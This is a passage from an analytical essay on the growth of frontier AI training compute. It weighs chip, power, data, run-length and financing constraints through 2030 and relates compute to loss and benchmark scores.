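Some models may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes his own estimates of model sizes, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He now thinks his earlier guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the initial training of the Opus 4 models was too high. He also lowered his guess for the model that Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January 2027, from 6 × 10²⁷ to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Part of that reduction comes from counting 16-bit operations instead of 8-bit ones. These are an outsider's guesses, but the new one would put Anthropic's next big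 model below the level that the 4× line has already reached.

The disclosure's implications for other developers are less clear. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he has no access to their figures. If he is right, OpenAI and Google may use considerably more compute for models of similar ability. But better methods inflate any compute estimate based on test scores, so the figures for other closed models from 2025 and 2026 may also be too high.

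### The largest models and the most capable ones

A model can be among the most capable without being among those trained with the most compute. In September 2025, two and a half years after GPT-4's release, Epoch AI noted that most state-of-the-art models released since GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. Threefold growth over that period is about 1.6× a year, while the compute of the largest models was growing several times faster.

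Some very large training runs have also failed to produce clearly better models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth passed the threefold mark without clearly outperforming the best models from other companies. Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer, even though xAI had pretrained it on more data than any earlier model. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that xAI had relied on brute force because money is easier to get than good algorithms. Radar Digital reports that GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index, compared with 149 for o3.

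The difference matters for regulation too, because some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. When Anthropic supported SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, it called a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ instead, and McCandlish says a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss some highly capable models, IT之家 reports. Anthropic expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models.

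The first premise of the argument about superintelligence therefore describes the wrong group of models. The four-to-five-fold rate comes from the largest training runs, but the date of superintelligence depends on the most capable models, whose training compute has recently grown much more slowly. A forecaster who takes the growth rate from Grok 4 and the capabilities from Claude is combining facts about different models. Correcting this mistake doesn't necessarily delay the date, because the most capable models improved a great deal during these years with only modest increases in compute.

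### Chip sales, data centres, budgets and final runs

Several other quantities also get called "AI compute", and they grow at different rates from the compute of a single training run.

| Quantity | Latest growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× | 7 months |
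| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | 7.6 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 6 months |
| Share of a company's compute used for final training runs | No regular data | – |

Chip sales have grown at this rate since 2024. In 2023 they grew about 6×, as companies rushed to buy the H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI found that the evidence for this was not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Quarterly sales count only newly sold chips. The total stock available for training, which includes chips from earlier years, roughly tripled in 2025.

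Most AI chips are never used in a frontier training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only about 20–30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest served other developers, cloud customers and systems such as those that choose posts for social media feeds. By taking a larger share, a leading developer can therefore expand its compute faster than the world's total for a while.

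The computing capacity of the largest data centre has grown faster than chip sales. In September 2024, the largest was xAI's Colossus 1, with about 100,000 H100 equivalents. By November 2026, it was Colossus 2, with 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI. Newer chips do more computing with the same power, so the record for electrical capacity has grown more slowly. It has doubled every 10 months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

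The recent rate of 3.3× a year is also faster than the 2.5× that Pilz and colleagues found for AI supercomputers up to early 2025, although the 3.3× figure comes from a different dataset and only about two years of records. If training runs kept getting longer by about 1.5× a year, as they did before 2024, a company that used all of the largest site could increase its training compute by 5× a year. A lack of large sites therefore can't easily explain a slowdown in 2026. But companies seldom reserve such a site for one run, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) rents out Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

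A company's spending indicates how much total compute it can afford. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Spending only roughly indicates the number of operations, because prices change. The performance per dollar of new AI chips has risen by 49% a year since 2023, but the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

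OpenAI has also published the electrical capacity of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this into a 17-fold increase in computing power, or about 4× a year. This is similar to the growth rate of the largest training runs, but the capacity figures cover all of OpenAI's computing, including answering users' questions.

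By the end of 2025, the five developers that Epoch AI tracks had very different amounts of compute:

| Developer | Estimated H100e, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

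SpaceXAI probably had less computing power than any of the other companies, yet it carried out the largest known training run. The others either did a larger run in secret or used their chips mainly for other purposes.

At OpenAI, at least, most compute goes to purposes other than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, with the rest split between final training runs and serving users. In 2025, research and training together took about half, and serving users took the other half. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion that year, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's.

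The boundary of a final training run isn't always clear either. A developer may use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute used to train the larger one. Leaving it out could greatly understate the compute needed to produce the smaller model.

Even with generous allowances for such problems, a final run can use a tiny part of a company's computing power. At 40% utilisation, the chips Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days. On SpaceXAI's smaller stock, a run the size of Grok 4 would take a little over three weeks. Either company could make its next run several times larger without buying more chips, by running fewer experiments or serving fewer users for a few months. Conversely, if a company's computing power quadruples in a year but it halves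 the share for its largest run, that run only doubles in size.

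## How long chips, power, time and money can sustain the growth

Training runs cannot outgrow the world's supply of chips forever. Suppose the compute of the largest run grows 4.5× a year and the computing power of the world's AI chips grows 2.5×. The run's share of the world's chips then rises 1.8× a year. If it starts at 1%, it reaches 100% after

ln 100 ÷ ln 1.8 ≈ 7.8 years

This is an illustration rather than a forecast, but its starting point is realistic. One percent of the chips operating at the end of 2025 was about 160,000 H100e, and xAI had between 100,000 and 200,000 chips when it trained Grok 4. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates that a frontier run uses about 2.5% of installed capacity and projects that capacity will grow 2.3× a year. With those figures, a single run would need every chip after 5.5 years.

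The illustration assumes that training runs stay the same length. If they also get 1.4× longer each year, the number of chips they need grows more slowly, and the share takes 18 years to rise from 1% to 100%. But run length is also limited, and developers may reach that limit soon.

Companies would run out of chips to add long before a single training run used every chip in the world. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the chip industry does.

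Each company could also use more of its existing compute for its largest training runs. Like OpenAI, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai use only a minority of their research compute for final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned supercomputers had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. A company can use up that tenfold margin only once, and doing so would sustain growth of 4.5× a year for about 18 months.

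### Wafers, packaging and memory

An AI chip has three main inputs: logic dies, which are cut from silicon wafers and do the arithmetic; stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the dies with data; and advanced packaging, which joins the dies and memory. The packaging usually uses CoWoS, a method from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes all three inputs as scarce since 2023, but some were scarcer than others in 2025. Epoch AI estimated how much of each input went to the four largest AI chip designers: Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon.

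| Input | World supply for chips made in 2025 | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | About 12% |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | Over 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | About $31.6 billion | Over 90% |

Packaging and memory were therefore the main limits on production that year. Manufacturers have expanded both quickly. CoWoS capacity rose from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. The HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, though these dollar figures also reflect price changes. Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components to 63% over those two years.

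Logic wafers looked plentiful in 2025 because most went into other products, such as phones. But in April 2026, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reported bottlenecks in both the most advanced wafers and packaging, with shortages spreading to production equipment and packaging materials.

AI chip production can still grow by outbidding phone makers for wafers, but only temporarily. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that production is growing about 1.65× a year, measured by silicon area, partly because AI is taking up spare capacity at TSMC. If the four designers' use of advanced wafers grew at that rate and supply stayed flat, their share would rise from 12% to 100% in a little over four years, or by about 2029. Supply will grow in the meantime, but once AI uses most of the advanced wafers, further growth will depend on building new factories.

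A chip shortage is still less likely than a power shortage to prevent one very large training run. Pilz and colleagues project that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 will contain two million chips. They estimate that manufacturers will make between 7.4 million and 144 million AI chips that year, so the supercomputer would take between 1% and 27% of them. Supply was still rising fast in late 2026. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

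### The largest run that 2030 might allow

Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether training compute could keep growing 4× a year to the end of the decade. On that trend, the largest training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. The report estimated how large a run each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030, in FLOP |
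|---|---|
| Power at one site (1–5 gigawatts) | 1 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites (2–45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips. The ranges are wide, though, and at the pessimistic end, power at a single site would allow a run only 20 times as large as Grok 4's.

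Latency limits how far training can grow because each training step has to wait for the one before it. Developers can process more examples in each step, but beyond a certain point this brings little benefit. Larger models therefore need more steps in sequence, and adding chips doesn't remove the wait. This limit is far enough away to ignore for the rest of the decade.

Data could become a problem sooner. Epoch AI's range starts from about 500 trillion words of unique text on the indexed web and allows for images, audio and video. Vladimir Nesov is more pessimistic in *Slowdown After 2028*. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token, as many recent ones do, save compute but require more text, perhaps 240 tokens per active parameter. With *N* active parameters, the rule for counting training compute gives

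6 × *N* × 240*N* = 1,440*N*² FLOP

A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would then need about 1,400 trillion tokens. Alibaba disclosed a dataset of 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3, and Meta disclosed one of 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Developers would have to repeat the larger dataset 35 times to reach 1,400 trillion, but they can repeat text only about five times with little loss. *AI in 2030* predicts that they will fill the gap with synthetic data, including the practice problems and solutions that models generate during reinforcement learning. If they do, a shortage of human text would change how developers use compute but might not reduce how much they use.

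### Electricity for a single run

To work out how much electricity a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need, Epoch AI started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained that model on 16,000 H100 chips, which needed about 1,700 watts each including cooling and other equipment, or 27 megawatts in total. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

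27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

Epoch AI rounded this to 6 gigawatts, about 0.5% of the generating capacity of the United States.

A year later, Epoch AI worked on a new forecast with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) projects that the largest run will need 1–2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4–16 gigawatts by 2030. It divides the growth of training compute by improvements in efficiency and increases in run length:

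growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

EPRI's forecast assumes that each year compute grows 4.2×, efficiency improves by 33–52% and runs get 10–20% longer. Under these assumptions, power demand grows about 2.6× a year from a base of roughly 100 megawatts in early 2025. This is faster than the past rate of 2.2×, mainly because EPRI expects run length to grow more slowly. EPRI considers the upper end of its range less achievable, and it did not model whether utilities could supply the power. It is also almost certain that compute growth of 4× a year will end by the 2030s unless the economy changes drastically.

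Pilz and colleagues instead extended the trends in their own data. On those trends, the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. They consider the chips and the money attainable and expect power to be the main constraint.

So far, companies have built faster than these trends predicted. The table compares the projections with the largest sites in Epoch AI's records.

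| Date of projection | Pilz and colleagues' projection | Largest site, actual or planned |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 500,000 H100e | 760,000 H100e (Meta's Prometheus, May 2026) |
| June 2027 | 1 million H100e | 1.5 million H100e (Colossus 2, by November 2026) |
| June 2028 | 3 million H100e | 3.7 million H100e (Meta's Hyperion, planned for January 2028) |

The comparison is approximate because the two datasets may convert chips into H100e slightly differently. Colossus 2 would need about 1.6 gigawatts if its chips were as efficient as OpenAI's average in late 2025, and somewhat less with newer chips. An estimate of 1.6 gigawatts is already within the 1–5 gigawatts that Epoch AI expected for a single site by 2030.

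Analysts disagree about whether the American grid can supply the rest. Fortune (2025) described an extreme bottleneck that Goldman Sachs thought could choke the industry's growth. It contrasted this with China, where the technology analyst Rui Ma found that people in the industry considered energy a solved problem.

Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks worries about US power are overblown. According to a summary of his views, *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, he expects gas plants, nuclear restarts and grid upgrades to add 20 gigawatts a year, and thinks memory and logic chips will be the limits instead. EPRI projects that US AI data centres will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 50 in 2030, or about 9 gigawatts a year. If Patel is right, AI would need less than half of the new supply.

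The construction record supports Patel's view, at least up to late 2026. Companies can also pay a lot for power, because without it their very expensive chips sit idle. Epoch AI estimated that the infrastructure to power a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, and that developers could add large amounts of gas or solar capacity within three to five years. xAI ran gas generators at its Memphis site while it waited for a larger grid connection.

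Several gigawatts of power are harder to find in one place than across a country. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility company, said that sites for 1-gigawatt data centres existed but a 5-gigawatt site would be difficult to find. Developers can get around this by training one model at several sites. Google DeepMind has trained Gemini models across data centres in different metropolitan areas.

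Epoch AI estimated that US data centres might have 90 gigawatts of power by 2030, with 60 going to other computing and 30 to AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI power and put 80% of its share into one distributed training run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts, more than enough for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP on Epoch AI's assumptions. A shortage of power is therefore more likely to raise costs and delay sites than to stop growth before 2030.

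### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020. This is a little slower than the 1.53× in its earlier breakdown, which covered a different group of models from 2018. A developer can double a run's compute without adding chips by using the same ones for twice as long.

Beyond a certain length, however, a developer does better by waiting. Suppose it wants to finish a model by a fixed date. It can start early and train for a long time, or start later with better algorithms and cheaper chips. If these improve by a combined factor of *g* each year, the effective compute from a run of *L* years on a given budget is proportional to

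*L* × *g*⁻ᴸ

This is greatest when *L* = 1 ÷ ln *g*. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3× a year and the price-performance of hardware 1.35× a year, so *g* is about 4.05 and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the length is 6.1 to 14.2 months. It expects the trend to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

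Known runs are consistent with that date. EPRI estimates that xAI trained Grok 3 for around 120 days, finishing in early 2025. If training runs lengthen by 1.4× a year, they would grow from 120 days to 8.6 months in a little over two years.

Lengthening a run past nine months reduces its effective compute, though only slightly. By the same formula, a twelve-month run gets about 6% less than the best one. Competition may keep runs shorter still, because a developer in the middle of a long run has no new model to release. Faster algorithmic progress would also lower the limit, to 5.7 months if algorithms improved 6× a year, the top of Epoch AI's range.

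If training runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall from 4.5× a year to 4.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 3.2×, and the million-fold increase from the first section would take 11.9 years instead of 9.2. Developers could compensate by adding chips faster, but a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 22 million H100e running for 8.6 months at 40% utilisation. That is nearly fifteen sites the size of Colossus 2, which would reach about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP under the same conditions. Switching fully to 8-bit arithmetic could halve the number of chips needed.

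### Why larger projects take longer to build

As projects grow, developers need things that take longer to make. Epoch AI estimates the lead time, from planning a project to deploying the model, at different levels of investment.

| Main task | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
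| Building a data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | About $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On these figures, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once, since they don't know what it will earn. They are more likely to fund one step, see how well the resulting products sell, and then decide about the next. Longer lead times delay each of those decisions. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's stock of compute, then worth about $15 billion and growing 2.2× a year, would reach $1 trillion around 2030 if the trend continued, but not until around 2035 with longer lead times.

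OpenAI has not slowed down so far. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Investors have evidently committed money to new projects before seeing returns from previous ones. Epoch AI acknowledged other ways to avoid the delay, such as applying for permits before raising money, and thought a tenfold increase might add as little as four months. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, and Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less.

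Growth will be harder to sustain with the next generation of sites. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 went from no computing capacity in February 2025 to 560,000 H100e in April 2026. Hyperion had no capacity in December 2024, and Epoch AI does not expect it to reach 3.7 million H100e until January 2028. As of June 2026, Epoch AI listed no site that would overtake Colossus 2 before October 2027. From Colossus 2 to Hyperion, the capacity of the largest site would grow about 2.2× a year, compared with 3.3× a year recently.

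That may be too pessimistic, because companies keep announcing and enlarging projects. When Epoch AI wrote about lead times, it expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, so Meta has since sped up its schedule. But a site that nobody has started by the end of 2026 is unlikely to set a record in 2027. Chip factories are even less flexible. A new factory has a lead time of four to five years, so it has to be under way by about now to supply many chips in 2030 or 2031.

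### Training costs and the money available

Chips get cheaper, so spending doesn't have to rise as fast as compute. Even so, research by Ben Cottier and colleagues, cited by EPRI, found that the cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4× a year. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading supercomputers has grown more slowly, at 1.9× a year. Their figure excludes research staff, whose cost has risen, and the extra cost of using the same machine for longer runs.

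Nesov bases the estimate of a slowdown on the cost of training systems. A system of 100,000 H100s, the kind that trained the largest models of 2024, cost $4–5 billion. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, planned for 2026, would cost $22–28 billion, so costs would grow about 2.35× a year. At that rate, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 cost borderline plausible and the 2030 cost out of reach unless AI has become far more useful by then.

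If spending per system stopped rising after 2028, compute would grow only as fast as chips get cheaper. Nesov calculates that growth would fall from 3.55× a year to about 1.4×. Training compute would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Some commenters on the post argue that the slowdown would be milder. One expects Nvidia to lose most of its profit margin once demand stops growing so fast, which would lower the cost of a data centre by 30–60%. Nesov answers that even a 60% saving would shorten the 22 years by less than three, because the saving happens only once. Another commenter starts from chip supply instead of budgets. If production grows 1.3× a year and chips improve 1.2× a year, compute would grow 1.56× a year, and the 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years.

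Pilz and colleagues' figure of $200 billion for 2030 is far lower than Nesov's $770 billion, mostly because they assume slower cost growth and leave out buildings and power. *AI in 2030* also projects about $200 billion. Even $200 billion is a large sum for one cluster, but companies' combined spending is already higher. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates the largest US technology companies' spending on compute clusters in 2026 at about $670 billion, or 2% of US GDP, and worldwide spending at almost $1 trillion.

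Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have paid for most of the expansion with cash from their operations. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that their capital spending would exceed that cash in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend on borrowing, selling shares or cutting other costs.

Sources disagree on whether investors will provide enough money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) cites Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, although leading developers plan projects costing far more than their profits. The Information reports that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. The consultancy McKinsey expects demand for data centres to reach as much as 156 gigawatts by 2030, which could cost about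 $7 trillion to meet. Epoch AI and The Information could both be right, since investors may fund the next site but refuse to fund one ten times larger.

AI revenue eventually has to cover the investment. If chips and buildings last about five years, a $200 billion cluster costs $40 billion a year before electricity and staff. An industry that keeps investing $1 trillion a year eventually has to replace $1 trillion of equipment a year, so it needs at least that much annual revenue to break even. *AI in 2030* points out that AI developers' revenue had been tripling each year, which would take it past hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. Anthropic's revenue has recently grown faster than that, rising from an annualised $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly approaching $45 billion by May.

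Revenue on that scale could justify today's spending, but continued growth of 4× a year would need much more. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, worldwide capital spending would have to more than double each year to sustain that rate. Doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

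### Growth through 2030 or a slowdown before then

There is a strong case that growth will continue for the next year or two. Companies are building large sites ahead of trend, and developers can still take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI expects its data centre capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 10 in 2027. *AI in 2030* examined compute, investment, data, hardware and energy and found no compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030. It projects that the largest models in 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest models did when it was written. More capable models also earn more revenue, which pays for more compute.

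The case for a slowdown between 2027 and 2029 is that several sources of growth run out at about the same time. Training runs can't get any longer, the largest technology companies use up their spare cash, and AI chips already take most of the advanced wafers. Training also competes for chips with the work of serving customers. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to serve it, which makes it expensive to reserve a huge site for one training run.

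If nobody has trained a model with more compute than Grok 4, the slowdown may already have begun. Training compute for the largest run would then have to grow about 4.4× a year from now to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, compared with 3× a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025.

Different growth paths lead to very different totals. The figures below are simple calculations from the rates above, measured from the end of 2026.

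| Growth path | Increase by the end of 2030 | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5× a year throughout | 410-fold | 4.6 years |
| 4.5× until mid-2027, then 3.2× as runs stop getting longer | 120-fold | 5.8 years |
| 3.55× until the end of 2028, then 1.56× | 31-fold | 12 years |
| 3.55× until the end of 2028, then 1.4× | 25-fold | 15 years |

The limit on how long a training run can last delays a thousandfold increase in compute by only about a year. A halt in spending growth delays it by seven to ten years, so finance matters most when predicting a date from compute growth. Growth through 2030 is technically possible, but growth near 4.5× a year would require spending that current revenue can't support. Some slowdown before 2030 therefore seems more likely than not, and its size depends mainly on AI revenue.

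Several observations in 2027 and 2028 would help to show whether the growth is continuing. The most direct would be a credible report of a training run above 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027, when growth of 4× a year from GPT-3 would reach that level. Developers may not publish how much compute a run used, but satellite images and permits show what they build. If the capacity of the largest site kept growing 3.3× a year, it would reach about 5 million H100e by November 2027. If it were still below 3 million in early 2028, the planned sites would be late.

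Spending plans for 2028 will also be informative. The largest technology companies have recently increased their spending by about 70% a year, which is less than the annual doubling that leading developers would eventually need. If those companies cut their plans while AI revenue is still rising quickly, investors have probably reached the limit of what they will risk. Orders for new chip factories and memory plants give the earliest signal about the years after 2030.

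Rental prices for chips can help identify the cause of a slowdown. If prices rise while shipments level off, developers want more chips than factories can make, and growth could recover when new factories open. Falling prices would suggest that customers or investors no longer want so much compute. In that case, new factories wouldn't help, and growth could fall towards the 1.4× a year that comes from cheaper chips.

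## How compute relates to capability

A forecast of superintelligence based on training compute has to estimate what abilities a given amount of compute will produce. Forecasters usually start from a scaling law, a formula that gives a model's loss from its size and the amount of its training data. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. To measure it, researchers take text the model did not see in training and calculate −ln *p* for each token, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token when predicting it. This value is 0.69 when *p* is 50% and 4.6 when *p* is 1%. The loss is the average over all the tokens.

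### The Chinchilla formula

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known scaling law in 2022. It takes its name from Chinchilla, the model they trained to test it:

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited data. No model's loss can fall below E, because even a perfect predictor cannot know exactly how a sentence will continue. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to more than 400 training runs and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

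A developer with a fixed compute budget C has to choose between a larger model and more data, because C ≈ 6ND. Making the model 1% larger means training it on about 1% fewer tokens. The larger size lowers A/Nᵃ by about *a* per cent of its value, and the missing data raise B/Dᵇ by about *b* per cent of its value. Loss is lowest where these two changes cancel:

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

Together with C = 6ND, this condition fixes how fast the model and the dataset should grow:

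N ∝ C^(b/(a+b)) = C^0.45

D ∝ C^(a/(a+b)) = C^0.55

Nᵃ and Dᵇ then both grow in proportion to C^(ab/(a+b)), so the formula reduces to

loss = E + K × C^(−ab/(a+b)) = 1.69 + K × C^(−0.154)

where K is another constant. The part above the floor is called the reducible loss. Ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70, a fall of about 30%. A year of growth at 4.5× multiplies it by 4.5^(−0.154) ≈ 0.79, a fall of about 21%.

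| Training compute | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4) | 0.140 | 1.83 |
| 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP (4.5 times as much) | 0.111 | 1.80 |
| 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP (ten times) | 0.098 | 1.79 |
| 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP (a thousand times) | 0.048 | 1.74 |
| 2 × 10³¹ FLOP (a million times) | 0.017 | 1.71 |

These figures assume DeepMind's methods and data from 2022, and they extrapolate far beyond the training runs used for the fit. Such extrapolation can work well, though. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. This is probably the best evidence that compute has predictable effects.

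The published constants were wrong. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a chart in the DeepMind paper and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With these values, the reducible loss falls by about 34% when compute grows tenfold and 24% in a year when it grows 4.5×.

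The correction has a larger effect on how developers should divide compute between parameters and training tokens. At GPT-4's compute, the published constants imply about 130 training tokens per parameter and the corrected ones imply about 17, close to the 20 that DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The corrected loss floor is also higher, so at GPT-4's compute the loss that could still be removed is 0.084 instead of 0.140.

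### Which abilities come with a lower loss

In the table, a millionfold increase in compute lowers the total loss from 1.83 to 1.71. This reduces perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, from 6.2 to 5.5. A model with a perplexity of 6.2 is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 6.2 equally likely tokens. The formula does not indicate whether a model with a perplexity of 5.5 could prove a theorem or run a company.

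Researchers can find out which abilities a model has at a given loss only by training and testing it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives examples using losses measured on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those losses. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be.

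Benchmarks link compute to ability more directly. Epoch AI combines many of them into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It covers 37 benchmarks, according to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

Meta's Llama models make it fairly easy to isolate the effect of compute, because each generation includes several sizes trained by similar methods. Meta trained all the Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens, so the 70-billion-parameter model took ten times the compute of the 7-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI scores the smaller model at 94.5 and the larger at 113.6. The Llama 3.1 models score 115.5 with 8 billion parameters, 125.1 with 70 billion and 127.7 with 405 billion.

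More compute brings higher scores when methods stay much the same. Tenfold growth in compute raised the score by 19 points for Llama 2, but almost sixfold growth between the two largest Llama 3.1 models raised it by less than three. Uncertainty in the scores could explain much of that difference, since the interval for the largest model runs from 115 to 131.

### Models with the same loss and different scores

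The link looks much weaker once methods change. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026), a response to OpenAI, published Anthropic's loss curve and compared losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported the numbers in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
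|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

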